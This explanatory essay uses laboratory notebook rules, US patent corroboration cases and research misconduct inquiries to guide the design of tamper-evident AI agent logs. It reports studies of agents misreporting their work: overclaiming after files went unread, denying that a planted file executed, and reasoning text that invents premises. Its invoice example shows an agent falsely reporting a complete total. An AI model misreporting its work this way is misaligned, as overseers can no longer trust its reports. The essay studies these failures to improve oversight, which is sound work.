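# Designing AI agent reasoning logs as tamper-evident, contemporaneous records for oversight

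## What agent logs and laboratory notebooks record

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as running commands or sending email, over many steps. The software around the model records what happened as a sequence of entries, and this log is often the only evidence an auditor or manager has afterwards. Laboratories faced a similar problem long before, because researchers often work unobserved and other people later have to decide whether to believe their accounts. Laboratories addressed this with the laboratory notebook, a bound book that researchers keep under strict rules.

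### A short run, entry by entry

Suppose a person asks an agent to add up a month's invoices and email the total to a bookkeeper. The log of the run might hold seven entries.

| Time | Entry | Who produced the content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01:02 | Request: total the twelve March invoices in this folder and email the figure to the bookkeeper | The person using the agent |
| 10:01:05 | Reasoning text: a short script could pull the total out of each file | The model |
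| 10:01:09 | Tool call: run the script on the folder | The model |
| 10:01:14 | Output: eleven totals adding up to $18,240, and an error for one unreadable file | The computer that ran the script |
| 10:02:11 | Tool call: send an email giving $18,240 as the March total | The model |
| 10:02:15 | Output: message accepted for delivery | The mail server |
| 10:02:20 | Final report: all twelve invoices totalled, figure sent | The model |

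Reasoning text, also known as chain of thought, is the words a model produces before it answers or acts. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to use with it. The model only writes the request. Separate software, called the harness, carries it out by passing it to the tool and returning the output to the model. The harness also gives the model its input, and it wrote and timestamped all seven log entries.

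Working systems follow this pattern. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) defines coding agents, a widely used kind of agent, as language-model systems that read files, write and execute code, and invoke command-line tools. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's hosted agent service, describes a design that separates the harness from the sandbox, where code runs, and from the session, an append-only log. Software can add entries to this log but cannot edit or remove earlier ones. The log sits outside the harness, so it survives if the harness crashes, but the harness still writes events to it.

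Real entries can contain more detail than the table shows. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) includes a constructed teaching example in which the entry for one email lists the agent's version, the user it acted for, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the permission the agent relied on and the time.

Tool outputs are hard to classify. The mail server accepted the message, but a reader of the log sees only the harness's copy of the server's reply. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of who can check such logs, therefore treats a tool output as something the harness filed. It has a separate category for material that somebody outside the harness wrote, which would include the mail server's own delivery log.

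### The notebook rules and the doubts they answer

Guides to keeping a notebook agree on most points, and the rules make sense once one asks what a suspicious reader might allege.

If someone tears an inconvenient page out of a bound notebook with numbered pages, the missing number shows it, as Ryan explains to trainees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Keeping a Lab Notebook*. Sheets can fall out of a ring binder, or its owner can remove them, and nobody can tell. The National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* (1999) warned that the US Patent Office gave loose-leaf notebooks no credence for this reason.

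Permanent ink makes it hard for the author to rub out one figure and write in another. Pasted-in items, such as graphs or printouts, carry a similar risk, since somebody could peel one off and substitute a better one. In *Laboratory or Inventor's Notebook*, Costanzo (2009) has the experimenter and the witness both sign and date across the edge of the attachment, so that part of each signature falls on the attachment and part on the page.

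A reader may also suspect that the author wrote the account weeks later, once it was clear which result would be useful. Researchers address this by dating every entry and writing as the work proceeds. Costanzo also suggests noting the laboratory's temperature and humidity as a way to verify an entry's date. But Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, point out that including a fact nobody could have predicted shows only that a document is no older than the fact. To show that a document existed before some moment, its author has to cause an event that other people can observe. A humidity reading therefore can't rule out late writing, because a researcher could note the reading on the day and write the rest of the entry a month later.

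Blank spaces in a notebook are a problem because someone could later add an entry under an old date. Ryan tells trainees not to skip pages and to cross out any unused part of a page. The National Cancer Institute considered a blank page suspicious in itself because it could mean that the researcher had not recorded the work in order.

A correction can make readers suspect that the author is hiding something. The usual rule is to strike through the mistake with a single line, so that it stays legible, and to sign and date the correction. The 1999 guide also called for a marginal note giving the reason. It cautioned against corrections in general, because even an honest one can look like later tampering, and recommended striking the passage and writing it out again.

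Even a carefully kept notebook could be made up. The 1999 guide wanted at least one other person, and two if possible, to sign and date each page as a witness that the researcher did the work. The witness had to know the field but take no part in the research. The present edition of the National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* asks for less, because the witness signs only as having "read and understood" the page. That signature can show that the page existed on that day and made sense, but not that the experiment took place. The University of New Orleans' *Laboratory Record Keeping Procedures* ask for the signature on the same day if possible and within a week at the latest, so it may establish a page's date only to within several days. A witness still provides corroboration that the author cannot, and *Record-Keeping and Proving Inventorship* (Burgy, MacAlpine and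 colleagues, 2021) gives the patent lawyer's view that the inventor's word alone is not enough.

Ryan also requires that all data go into the notebook, including outliers, failed experiments and results that contradict earlier ones. Binding can't enforce this rule, because the page numbers show when a page has been torn out but not when the researcher never wrote up an experiment.

### Four questions about any entry

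The doubts behind the notebook rules come down to four questions, which apply equally to an agent's log:

- Dating: did the author write the entry at the time it bears?
- Integrity: has the entry stayed the same since then?
- Completeness: does every event that should have an entry have one?
- Truth: did things happen as the entry describes?

Financial auditors already distinguish occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. Zhao borrows this distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard. *Auditable Agents* (2026) instead lists five dimensions, which include whether an auditor can determine if an action complied with a policy and who was responsible for it. These questions concern what a log can be used for, and an auditor can hardly settle them while the entries themselves are in doubt.

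A log can do well on three of the four questions and still fail on completeness. Dai and colleagues found a case in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, which they ran exactly as released. SWE-agent can handle only one tool call at a time, so if a model puts three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and tells the model to send just one. It logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Every entry in the resulting log is true, but even if the times are also right and nobody has touched the file since, a reader cannot learn from it what the model first tried to do.

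Dai and colleagues noticed the gap only because their test environment separately recorded the traffic between harness and model. SWE-agent refused replies in 19 of its 28 runs with one vendor's model, either for this reason or because it rejected a value in a tool call. Of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not have told from a log alone whether it was one of the 33.

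### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Anyone can tear a page out of a bound notebook, but the tear will be visible. The notebook is therefore tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect a later change, rather than tamper-proof, meaning that nobody could change it at all. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) defines a tamper-evident audit trail as a record whose design makes later modification, deletion or gaps detectable.

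Vendors and operators sometimes claim that their logs are tamper-proof, not just tamper-evident. Zhao examines the statement "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" and concludes that an auditor cannot verify the "tamper-proof" part. An auditor can check signatures and compare the log with a fingerprint of it that another party holds. A match is good evidence that the log has not changed since the other party received the fingerprint, but it does not show that nobody could have changed it.

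A well-built log shows when somebody has deleted an entry, but not when an event never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. The recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives them all. Laboratory notebooks have the same weakness with experiments that nobody wrote up.

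A paper notebook is tamper-evident because its ink, glue and stitching show damage. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) started from the laboratory notebook, with its sewn-in, numbered pages, and noted that a digital document can be changed without leaving any mark on the disk or tape that holds it. They concluded that the protection had to be in the data itself. Their proposals included linking the fingerprints of successive documents, much as hash chains now link entries in agent logs.

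Laboratories took longer to accept electronic records. In 1999 the National Cancer Institute told researchers not to rely on them and to paste signed, witnessed printouts into their notebooks. NIH, its parent body, has since reversed that advice. NIH's in-house researchers could not start new paper notebooks after June 30, 2024 (Hill, 2024, *Keeping an Electronic Lab Notebook*), and New York Medical College (2025) no longer permits them as of March 30, 2026.

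Electronic notebooks automate much of the record-keeping once done with pen and bound paper. Most add the page number, date, time and user's name. In LabArchives, an NIH-approved system, researchers can delete their own comments but not their data. Researchers who keep notebooks in ordinary word-processing documents must enter the name, date and page number themselves, and they still strike through mistakes and initial the corrections.

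After the move to electronic notebooks, NIH's *Guidelines and Policies for the Conduct of Research* (2025) still require a witness for work that may lead to a patent. Someone who understands the research but is not a co-inventor must periodically sign and date the entries. Readers of a paper notebook have to trust the researcher to date entries honestly, while readers of an electronic one have to trust the software that dates them and whoever can change its settings. The National Cancer Institute's current guide therefore recommends write-once storage and warns against any dating method that people can alter.

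### Entries made at the time and explanations given afterwards

A contemporaneous entry is one that its author writes when the event happens. In the invoice run, the error for the twelfth file is contemporaneous. The final report is a later account of the finished work, and it is false because the script read only eleven invoices. The log is an accurate record of what the model wrote at 10:02:20, but a reader who takes the report as a description of the work will be wrong.

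Misleading reports by agents are common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues such false claims and finds that 69.3% of them overstate what the work achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done, but it had put the work on a different branch from the one the user had asked about.

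Entries made during a run can record information that the final report leaves out. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces containing a planted file that a program would load in place of a genuine code module. The agent expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 74% of the trials in which the planted code ran, but most of those trials ended without a report that mentioned the security issue. In one trial, the agent denied in its final report that the file had ever run, although independent logs of the environment showed 19 executions.

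Asking a model afterwards why it acted is a poor substitute for a log. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models match written answers to authors of different ages, then revealed the correct matches and asked for an explanation. The model whose explanation described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of how the model judged.

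A log entry can record a model's reasoning text at the time it was produced and still misstate how the model reached its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had produced any reasoning text, and could change the answer by altering that activity. When they steered a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented premises to support that answer in the reasoning text that followed.

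## What patent tribunals accept a notebook as proving

Until March 2013, if two people each applied to patent the same invention in the United States, the patent generally went to whoever had invented it first. The Patent Office settled these disputes in a proceeding called an interference, and the loser could appeal to a court. Laboratory notebooks were often the main evidence. Judges had to decide, often many years after the work, what a signed page, an unsigned page or a colleague's memory could prove, while the rival's lawyers challenged the evidence.

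### Why an inventor's word is not enough

US patent law divides inventing into two stages, conception and reduction to practice. In *Singh v. Brake* (2003), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, described conception as forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. To reduce the invention to practice, the inventor has to build the thing or perform the process, with every feature in the disputed claim, and establish that it works for its intended purpose. Filing a patent application also counts as reduction to practice, as of the filing date.

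Priority goes to the first party to reduce the invention to practice, unless the other party conceived it first and worked diligently to reduce it to practice. The party that filed later usually has to prove that it invented first. In *Price v. Symsek* (1993), the Federal Circuit held that a challenger to an issued patent must show that its account is "highly probable". If both applications were pending at the same time, the challenger need only show that its account is more likely true than not.

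Under either standard, an inventor's testimony needs corroboration, which is support from a source independent of the inventor. The court in *Price* traced this rule to an 1897 decision, *Mergenthaler v. Scudder*, where the court reasoned that anyone can claim to have had an idea on a certain day, so accepting such claims without corroboration would tempt people to commit perjury and leave rivals almost no way to rebut them. The court in *Price* added that honest witnesses can convince themselves over time that they conceived a valuable invention.

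In *Do Documents Generated by an Inventor Have to Be Corroborated?* (2007), the patent lawyers Gholz and Wilcox explain that an inventor's testimony gets no weight without corroboration, however believable the inventor seems. Co-inventors cannot corroborate one another, but relatives apparently can. This surprises Gholz and Wilcox, who point out that the supporting witness in *Price* was Christine Price, the corporate secretary of Price's company.

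### Witnessing a page and witnessing an experiment

In *Hahn et al. v. Wong* (1989), the Patent Office's Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences heard a dispute between chemists at Dow and Shell over a polymer. Stephen Hahn of Dow swore that he had made it, and attached notebook pages and plots from laboratory instruments. Two colleagues swore that they had read and understood certain pages, and one had signed a page.

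The Board held that the colleagues had proved only that the pages existed. Neither explained how he could know that Hahn had done the work described on them. The plots might identify the polymer, but only Hahn connected them to an experiment. The Board also refused to accept a date just because it appeared on an exhibit. Copies of two pages were stamped October 10, 1984, more than a year before Shell's filing date, but neither colleague's affidavit said when he had read the pages.

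Hahn's lawyers then offered more evidence and admitted that they had not fully appreciated the need for corroboration independent of the inventor. The Board refused to consider the new evidence, because ignorance of the law did not excuse leaving it out the first time. The dissenters did look at it and would have let the case continue. Hahn lost because he had not shown in time that anyone else knew about the work. The ruling does not show that he was lying, or even that he was late with the invention. The Board quoted a 1959 decision that recognized how awkward the corroboration requirement is for honest scientists, who normally take each other's reports on faith, and recommended that a researcher share a laboratory with someone else.

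In *Gould v. Schawlow*, a notary witnessed nine pages of Gould's notebook on November 13, 1957. He later testified that the pages were full when he signed them, but he had not read them and said he would not have understood them. The Board found that Gould had proved neither conception nor diligence.

A witness who watched the work can confirm much more, even if he signs the page late. In *Berry v. Webb* (1969), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the Federal Circuit's predecessor, considered tiny sapphire fibers that Berry had grown at du Pont. Simmons, a chemist in the same laboratory, had watched the experiments and seen the material, though he usually signed the notebook some time afterwards. Colleagues had identified the samples by X-ray. The Board accepted nearly all of this evidence but ruled for Berry's rivals at Union Carbide, because the claim required fibers about 3 to 50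 microns wide and only Berry's own notes and testimony gave their width.

The court reversed the ruling on the fibers. It asked what incentive Berry could have had to falsify the widths, since he could hardly have foreseen a dispute about those limits when he recorded the widths. Simmons's testimony also showed that the notebook existed and Berry had kept it properly. But Berry lost on a second claim, which covered flat crystals of a certain thickness. His notebook gave their width but not their thickness, and the court would not assume that some of the hundreds of crystals must have been thin enough.

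In *Grasselli v. Dewing* (1976), the Board concluded that a witness's signature on a notebook page showed only that the page existed when she signed it. Miller, one of the inventors, had dated the page August 22, 1966. His colleague Friedrich signed it on September 1 and later swore that she had observed the experiment. Cross-examination revealed that she had probably been on vacation that week in August, and her own notebook had no entries for August 22 or 23.

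The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals nevertheless accepted the page. Friedrich's desk was next to Miller's, and she had watched many related experiments from beginning to end. The page came from a long, organized research program, and nobody disputed that it was genuine. Other pages from the program had similar gaps, of one to nine days, between Miller's date and Friedrich's signature. Even September 1 was six months before the rival's earliest date. The court held that it could find corroboration in the dated signature of someone who understood the page.

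That appears to conflict with *Hahn*, where two chemists had also understood what they read. The difference seems to be in the other evidence. Friedrich had seen other experiments in the series and could describe how Miller worked, while Hahn's colleagues reported only reading.

### Helpers, dead colleagues and labelled samples

A person can be present during an experiment and still be unable to corroborate it. *Gortatowsky v. Anwar* (1971) was a contest between an inventor whose application Coca-Cola had licensed and two whose application belonged to PepsiCo, over soft-drink emulsions in which caramel was the only emulsifying agent. Gortatowsky said he had made five of them in August and October 1963, before his rivals filed that December. His assistant, Tatum, had fetched supplies and knew that Gortatowsky was working with caramel and corn oil, but could not say whether the mixture contained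 anything else. Tatum therefore could not confirm the point that mattered, that caramel was the only emulsifying agent.

Gortatowsky's notebook did not supply the missing evidence. Nobody had read and witnessed the pages, and he admitted that he kept them in chronological order only "to a degree" and sometimes left blanks that he might fill in later. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals found no adequate evidence even that the notebook had existed and been properly kept at the time. Gholz reports that the most frequent problem he has seen with inventors' documents is blanks that the inventor filled in long after the date on the page.

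A week earlier, in *Anderson v. Pieper* (1971), the same court had accepted a notebook whose author had died before the case was heard. The case concerned a way of making solid polyethylene. Truett, one of the inventors, prepared a mixture at du Pont in March 1954 and took it to the company's high-pressure laboratory. Three employees there testified about heating it and adding ethylene gas, but they could not say whether the product was solid. Dr. Merckling, the notebook's author, then tested the samples and recorded the results. Colleagues witnessed his entries within days but had not seen the tests.

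The Board dismissed the entries as hearsay. The court reversed because witnesses had identified Merckling's handwriting and explained how the laboratory kept its notebooks, and Merckling himself could not testify. It also mattered that the inventors needed the notebook for only one point, which was unsurprising given that Pieper's own patent application indicated that the method yielded solid material across a wide range of temperatures and pressures.

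Outside testing is weaker corroboration when the inventor controls what the tester knows. Gholz and Wilcox describe *Schendel v. Curtis* (1996), in which Schendel gave three people samples he had labelled as a certain protein. Their test results were consistent with the label, but they had no independent knowledge of what was in the samples. The Federal Circuit found the corroboration insufficient.

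### The rule of reason

No formula determines how much corroboration is enough. Courts apply what they call a rule of reason, which means considering all the relevant evidence together to decide whether the inventor's story is credible. *Price* set out eight factors from an earlier case:

- the delay between the event and the trial
- whether the corroborating witnesses have an interest in the outcome
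- whether anything contradicts or discredits the testimony
- whether there is corroboration
- how familiar the witnesses are with the details of the invention
- how improbable the claimed earlier use was, given the state of the art
- the invention's impact on the industry
- the relationship between the witness and the person said to have used the invention earlier

The fourth factor looks circular, and the court added that the list does not remove the need for some corroborating evidence. Under the rule of reason, that evidence can take different forms. No one needs to have watched the inventor work, and several pieces of evidence that prove little individually may be enough together.

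*Price* was a dispute over a system for recovering waste heat. Price relied partly on a drawing dated March 20, 1982, which Christine Price remembered seeing around that date. The Board gave her evidence no weight because she had not shown that she understood the drawing. The Federal Circuit found this unreasonable because the judges could see for themselves what the drawing showed and needed her testimony only for the date. The court sent the case back for the Board to weigh all the evidence again.

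The two stages of invention, conception and reduction to practice, also call for different evidence. A drawing or notebook page can itself contain an idea, so proof that the page existed by a certain date is strong evidence of conception. The same proof is weaker evidence of reduction to practice, because an experiment described on the page may not have been carried out. In *Brown v. Barbacid*, the Federal Circuit accordingly accepted a colleague's testimony, together with notebooks, as corroborating conception but found the colleague's evidence too vague to corroborate reduction to practice.

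### Pages witnessed late or not at all

In 2000 the Federal Circuit considered the notebook of Singh, a Genentech scientist who was trying to produce a human protein in yeast. Colleagues had witnessed his entries only several years after he made them. The court held that late witnessing did not destroy all the entries' value as evidence of conception, and returned the case to the patent board. Gholz and Wilcox object that a late signature can help show that the idea existed on the day of signing, but not on the date written at the top of the page.

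Singh lost anyway when the case came back in 2003. On November 24, 1982, he had marked a stretch of DNA as the "sequence to be removed", ordered a short piece of DNA and cancelled the order the same day. On December 1 he ordered a different piece, which matched the DNA on either side of the unwanted stretch. An independent chemist confirmed making it on December 20. Singh said he had always planned to use it to cut out the unwanted stretch by a particular method. But his notebook did not describe the method, and nothing else confirmed what he meant to do with the piece. The Federal Circuit thought it just as plausible that he had wanted it as a probe, for detecting DNA from which the stretch had already been removed.

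In *Medichem, S.A. v. Rolabo, S.L.* (2006), the Federal Circuit considered a laboratory with much worse records. Two Barcelona drug makers had patented overlapping processes for making loratadine, the allergy drug sold as Claritin. Medichem said it had carried out the process in spring 1996, before Rolabo's filing date of February 26, 1997. As evidence, it offered its inventors' unwitnessed notebooks, test results showing loratadine, and the notebook of Lola Casas, an employee who was not an inventor.

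The test results showed at most that Medichem had the chemical, not which process had produced it, so its case depended on Casas's notebook. Casas had dated the notebook but not signed it, nobody had witnessed it, and she did not testify. One of the inventors said that she and Casas had written in each other's notebooks and that this was not unusual. The court would therefore have had to rely on an inventor to identify which entries were independent of the inventors. Medichem had also admitted fraudulently backdating other documents about supposed work in 1995. The court gave the notebook little weight and reversed the award of priority to Medichem.

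The court explained in *Medichem* that judges may weigh an inventor's notebook, unlike oral testimony, without first requiring corroboration. An unwitnessed notebook still cannot prove reduction to practice on its own. Gholz and Wilcox think documents should get no special treatment. They argue that if people might lie under oath when facing hostile questions, there is little reason to trust what they wrote alone in the laboratory. A colleague of theirs counters that an expert can examine the ink and tell whether someone wrote parts of a page years apart. Gholz and Wilcox reply that parties to an interference do not routinely get access to their opponent's originals.

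### Testimony and electronic files in recent cases

*Dionex Softron v. Agilent* (2023) shows how far good witnesses can make up for poor documents. The case concerned a system for separating and measuring chemicals in a mixture. Agilent's inventor, Kretz, said he had a working prototype by June 1, 2007, six months before Dionex's earliest claimed conception. According to Knobbe Martens' *Dionex Softron GmbH v. Agilent Technologies, Inc.*, the document supporting this claim was last modified after the prototype's supposed date. But a witness who was not an inventor testified that the document already showed the required features by the prototype's supposed date, and two witnesses had seen the prototype work.

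The Federal Circuit upheld the Board's decision for Agilent. As Morgan Lewis' *Only Minimal Evidence Needed to Satisfy Corroboration Requirement in Priority Contests* (2023) explains, Dionex had argued that the Board should hold the shortage of documents from the time and the absence of testimony from Kretz's co-inventor against Agilent. The court left that choice to the Board and asked only whether substantial evidence supported the Board's finding. Another panel of the Board might have weighed the same evidence differently.

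Electronic notebooks are admissible too. Buchanan's *Bytes from Stone*, a law firm's note on electronic records, advises scientists to protect the records' integrity so that judges will find them as credible as bound books. Two cases show that digital evidence can fail when it depends on the inventor's word. Winston & Strawn's *Inventor Testimony Alone Not Sufficient to Show Invention Date* describes a case in which an inventor testified that certain dates came from the metadata of computer files, but the patent owner never submitted the files. The tribunal had only the inventor's word, and the proof failed. Finnegan, another law firm, reports a case in which the company Apator relied on an inventor's emails and drawings. The emails mentioned attachments without naming them, and the inventor's declaration identified the drawings as those attachments. The Federal Circuit found that this evidence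 still depended on the inventor.

### What remains since 2013

The United States now gives a patent to the first inventor to file an application. Interferences survive only for claims with an effective filing date before March 16, 2013, so they are becoming rare. *Don't Throw Away Lab Notebooks* (Tridico and Bhattacharyya, 2012), written shortly before the change, lists several remaining uses for notebooks. An applicant who accuses a rival of taking their invention must corroborate their claim that they disclosed it to the rival. A company that used a process commercially before someone else patented it can defend itself against an infringement claim, but needs clear and convincing evidence of that use. Notebooks can also help show who should be named as an inventor, which matters because naming the wrong people can invalidate a patent.

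The best-known recent interference is the dispute over CRISPR gene editing in plant and animal cells. In *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute* (2025), the Federal Circuit set aside the Board's finding that the California side had not conceived the invention first. It sent the case back because the Board had wrongly held that conception required the California scientists to know their idea would work. The evidence included notebooks and emails, but the ruling did not depend on whether anyone had witnessed the pages.

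### Applying the rulings to an agent's log

The agent in the earlier example totalled eleven invoices and reported twelve. If its operator had sent a fingerprint of the log to an outside party straight after the run, that party, much like Gould's notary, could confirm that the log existed by then but would know nothing about the invoices. To corroborate the total, something other than the agent would have to observe the work, as Simmons did in *Berry*. A file server that kept its own list of the files the script opened might do this. The mail server's delivery log is more like Merckling's notebook, because it can show only that the message was sent, not whether the total was right.

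By the logic of *Hahn*, an agent's reasoning text can't corroborate its final report, because the same model wrote both. A second model that checks only the agent's summary is like Schendel's testers, who knew only what they read on the samples' labels. *Medichem* is a reason to give each agent a separate identity in the log, so that readers can tell which agent wrote each entry. It is less clear whether another copy of the same model should count as independent. The copy doesn't stand to gain a share in a patent, but it may well make the same mistakes.

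*Singh* and the second claim in *Berry* concern what the log contains. An outside record can confirm that an agent ran a command without showing why it did so, and a log that omits a quantity cannot prove it later, however well it is sealed. Blank fields left for a program to fill in later would be open to the objection that defeated Gortatowsky. *Grasselli* suggests that a short delay before an outsider signs need not disqualify a record, but ten days is a long time for an agent that can finish its work in minutes. *Dionex* would be of little help to an operator with a poor log, because there may have been no colleagues watching the agent.

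The comparison fails on motive, because inventors stand to gain money from an early date and agents do not. The corroboration rule exists to stop inventors from lying for that money. An agent's tendencies come from its training and from the instructions and pressures of its deployment, and agents give misleading reports of routine work even when no dispute is expected. A judge could reasonably ask why Berry would have falsified a width in 1955, but the lack of an apparent motive is much weaker evidence that an agent's report is true. The company running the agent may also have a financial interest in what the log shows, and it often controls the software that writes the log.

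Human witnesses can be cross-examined and punished for perjury, but an agent cannot be punished in that way, so an auditor has to question the people who built and ran the system.

Patent tribunals also don't test whether a notebook is complete. The inventor is trying to prove that something happened, so the tribunal asks only whether it did. An inventor who left out twenty failed experiments could still win with one well-witnessed success. Someone overseeing an agent often needs to know about events that nobody wanted to record, and the corroboration rule doesn't help uncover them.

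## What misconduct inquiries learn from notebooks

The accuser in a misconduct inquiry usually has to prove that the researcher made up the work, whereas in a patent dispute the person who kept the notebook has to prove that the work happened. A researcher who would lose a patent case because of a disorderly notebook can therefore still avoid a finding of misconduct. Misconduct investigators also need to know what a researcher left out.

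### A notebook assembled after the experiments

In April 1986 the journal *Cell* published a paper reporting that adding an antibody gene to mice changed which antibodies they made from their own genes. Thereza Imanishi-Kari's laboratory at MIT had tested the antibodies, and David Baltimore's had done the molecular biology. In May, Margot O'Toole, a researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found 17 pages in a colleague's notebook that seemed to contradict the paper.

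Scientists at Tufts, MIT and NIH reviewed the dispute and found no misconduct, though the NIH reviewers did find errors that needed correcting. A congressional subcommittee subpoenaed the data in June 1988, before NIH announced its findings in January 1989. It also asked the Secret Service, whose document examiners usually deal with forged currency and identity papers, to study the notebooks. In October 1994 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service, concluded that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated and falsified data. It joined in a proposal to bar her from federal grants and contracts for ten years.

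Imanishi-Kari appealed to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board. A panel of two board members and an independent scientist held a six-week hearing, with more than 70 original notebooks in evidence. In *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), the panel found that ORI had not proved any of its charges.

The main evidence in the case was a loose-leaf binder called the I-1 notebook. ORI alleged that Imanishi-Kari had made up some of its pages after O'Toole's challenge, to support results already published. ORI claimed that for one set of pages, she had pasted in old printouts and invented the handwritten numbers beside them.

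Imanishi-Kari kept her experimental plans in a spiral notebook and her printouts loose or in folders. Baltimore testified that some printouts were yellowing on her window sill, but that she could find any result as fast as if she had a notebook in front of her. She pasted or copied results onto pages afterwards, sometimes months later, and often estimated the dates. She put the binder, I-1, together on a lawyer's advice before giving it to NIH in July 1988. The Secret Service examiners mistook I-1 for a chronological record written as the experiments took place.

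Part of the confusion came from the word "contemporaneous". The subcommittee had asked whether she created the notebooks contemporaneously with the experiments. Her former lawyer said in 1989 that she had, but that on a strict reading this was true only of the printouts and X-rays, because she had written everything else after each experiment ended. The examiners took this as a yes. The panel concluded that they had therefore directed much of their evidence against a claim she had never made. Even if she wrote a page in 1986, its data could have come from 1984.

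### What ink, paper and printouts could show

The laboratory's radiation counters printed their results on paper tape, most of it yellowish. Some I-1 pages dated 1985 had greener tape. The examiners compared them with other MIT researchers' notebooks, 26 at first and eventually about 60, and found no green tape dated after January 1984. The print on one set of tapes dated June 1985 also matched the print on tapes dated between November 1981 and April 1982. ORI inferred that Imanishi-Kari had used old tapes to fake new experiments.

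The panel thought the comparison set was too incomplete to support this. Researchers took their notebooks with them when they left MIT, and many threw printouts away after copying the numbers. People also removed partly used rolls of tape before long runs and finished them later. A "full match" meant the same typeface and ink formula, and similar ink darkness. But at least two printers had virtually identical typefaces, and the building manager replaced broken printers several times a year without recording it. One ink formula might have been used in hundreds of thousands of ribbons.

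Tests of the ink and paper had similar limits. Comparing inks could show that two different pens had been used, but not that the same pen had. Flaws in a pad's printed lines could run through a whole batch of pads, so a shared flaw did not prove that two pages came from the same pad.

The examiners also used an electrostatic device to reveal the dents that writing leaves on the sheet below. These dents gave evidence about the order in which pages were written, but not about the year. Dents from a page dated 1986 appeared on one dated 1984, and the examiners concluded that Imanishi-Kari had written the 1986 page first, while both sheets were still on the pad. The panel pointed out that she could have stacked loose sheets, or folded a blank sheet back over one she had already filled in.

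According to the panel, the green tape would have been much stronger evidence if it had first become available after the supposed date of the experiments. Paper that did not yet exist on the date written on the page would prove that date wrong. Finding old paper on a later page proves little, because people can store paper for years.

The most informative trace was a number that one of the counters occasionally printed on its tapes. Tapes on pages dated March 20 and March 21, 1985 had the numbers 1447 and 2799, and the examiners had seen no comparable one-day jump in any other notebook. Imanishi-Kari accepted that the tapes were probably not made a day apart, assuming they came from the same counter. The panel agreed that at least one date was probably wrong but did not infer fraud. Imanishi-Kari had no apparent reason to move the experiments to March, and she had left the numbers on these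 tapes, though she had cut them off most of her others when cutting the tapes into strips.

Physical evidence sometimes supported Imanishi-Kari. One dispute concerned control measurements, which show how high a reading can be when there is nothing to detect. If the controls belonged to the paper's main experiment, the threshold for a positive result looked too low. She and her colleague Moema Reis remembered the controls as part of a later retest. The dents on the next page fitted their account, because they included parts of both the controls and the retest results but nothing from the main experiment.

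ORI also relied on statistics. People who invent numbers tend to favor certain digits, and 1, 3, 7 and 8 appeared more often than other digits in some of the handwritten counts. The panel answered that Imanishi-Kari rounded irregularly when she copied real numbers, which could produce the same pattern. ORI's second statistician said he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

The panel also doubted that anyone would forge such unhelpful data. Many of the disputed pages contained strange or conflicting results, and one of ORI's own experts testified that people who fake experiments usually produce data that are "too sharp". However, a clever forger could add some disorder, and the panel acknowledged that no hearing could completely rule out improper action. Its decision that ORI failed to prove fabrication does not establish that every page was accurate.

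The Secret Service's own records showed how hard it is to reconstruct old work. One examiner had sometimes relied on "cryptic" notes, and many of the ink-test plates had broken or faded. He said other analysts should repeat the tests rather than try to interpret his worksheets.

### Published figures with no records behind them

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, left investigators far less to examine. Between 1998 and 2001, he and his co-authors published remarkable results on superconductors and molecular transistors. Managers heard about problems with his work in autumn 2001 but blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds That One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*. The following spring, they learned that figures from supposedly different experiments looked alike and appointed a committee.

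*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations against Jan Hendrik Schön, involving 25 papers, and found misconduct in 16 of the allegations. Schön had not kept proper laboratory notebooks. He had deleted nearly all his raw data files, reportedly because his computer lacked room for them, and no working devices remained for repeating the measurements. The committee had to work mainly from the published figures, the processed data behind some of them, and what Schön and his colleagues told it.

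That was still enough to show that many of the figures were false. Electrical measurements contain random noise, so two separate experiments should never produce exactly the same fluctuations. Some of Schön's curves had identical noise, even though he had presented them as measurements of different devices. Other data were implausibly precise, and some points came from a mathematical formula instead of a measurement. Schön admitted some of the substitutions but maintained that he had observed the effects. The committee could show that a curve did not come from the experiment named in the caption, but without raw data or devices it could hardly establish what he had measured, if anything.

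Schön's missing records did not protect him, but they may have left some questions open. Times Higher Education reported that the committee found six more cases "worrying". The journalist Peter Weiss noted that the committee also treated the failure to keep records as a breach of accepted scientific practice. The committee cleared Schön's co-authors of misconduct, but none of them had witnessed his most important results.

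### Missing records under the US misconduct rule

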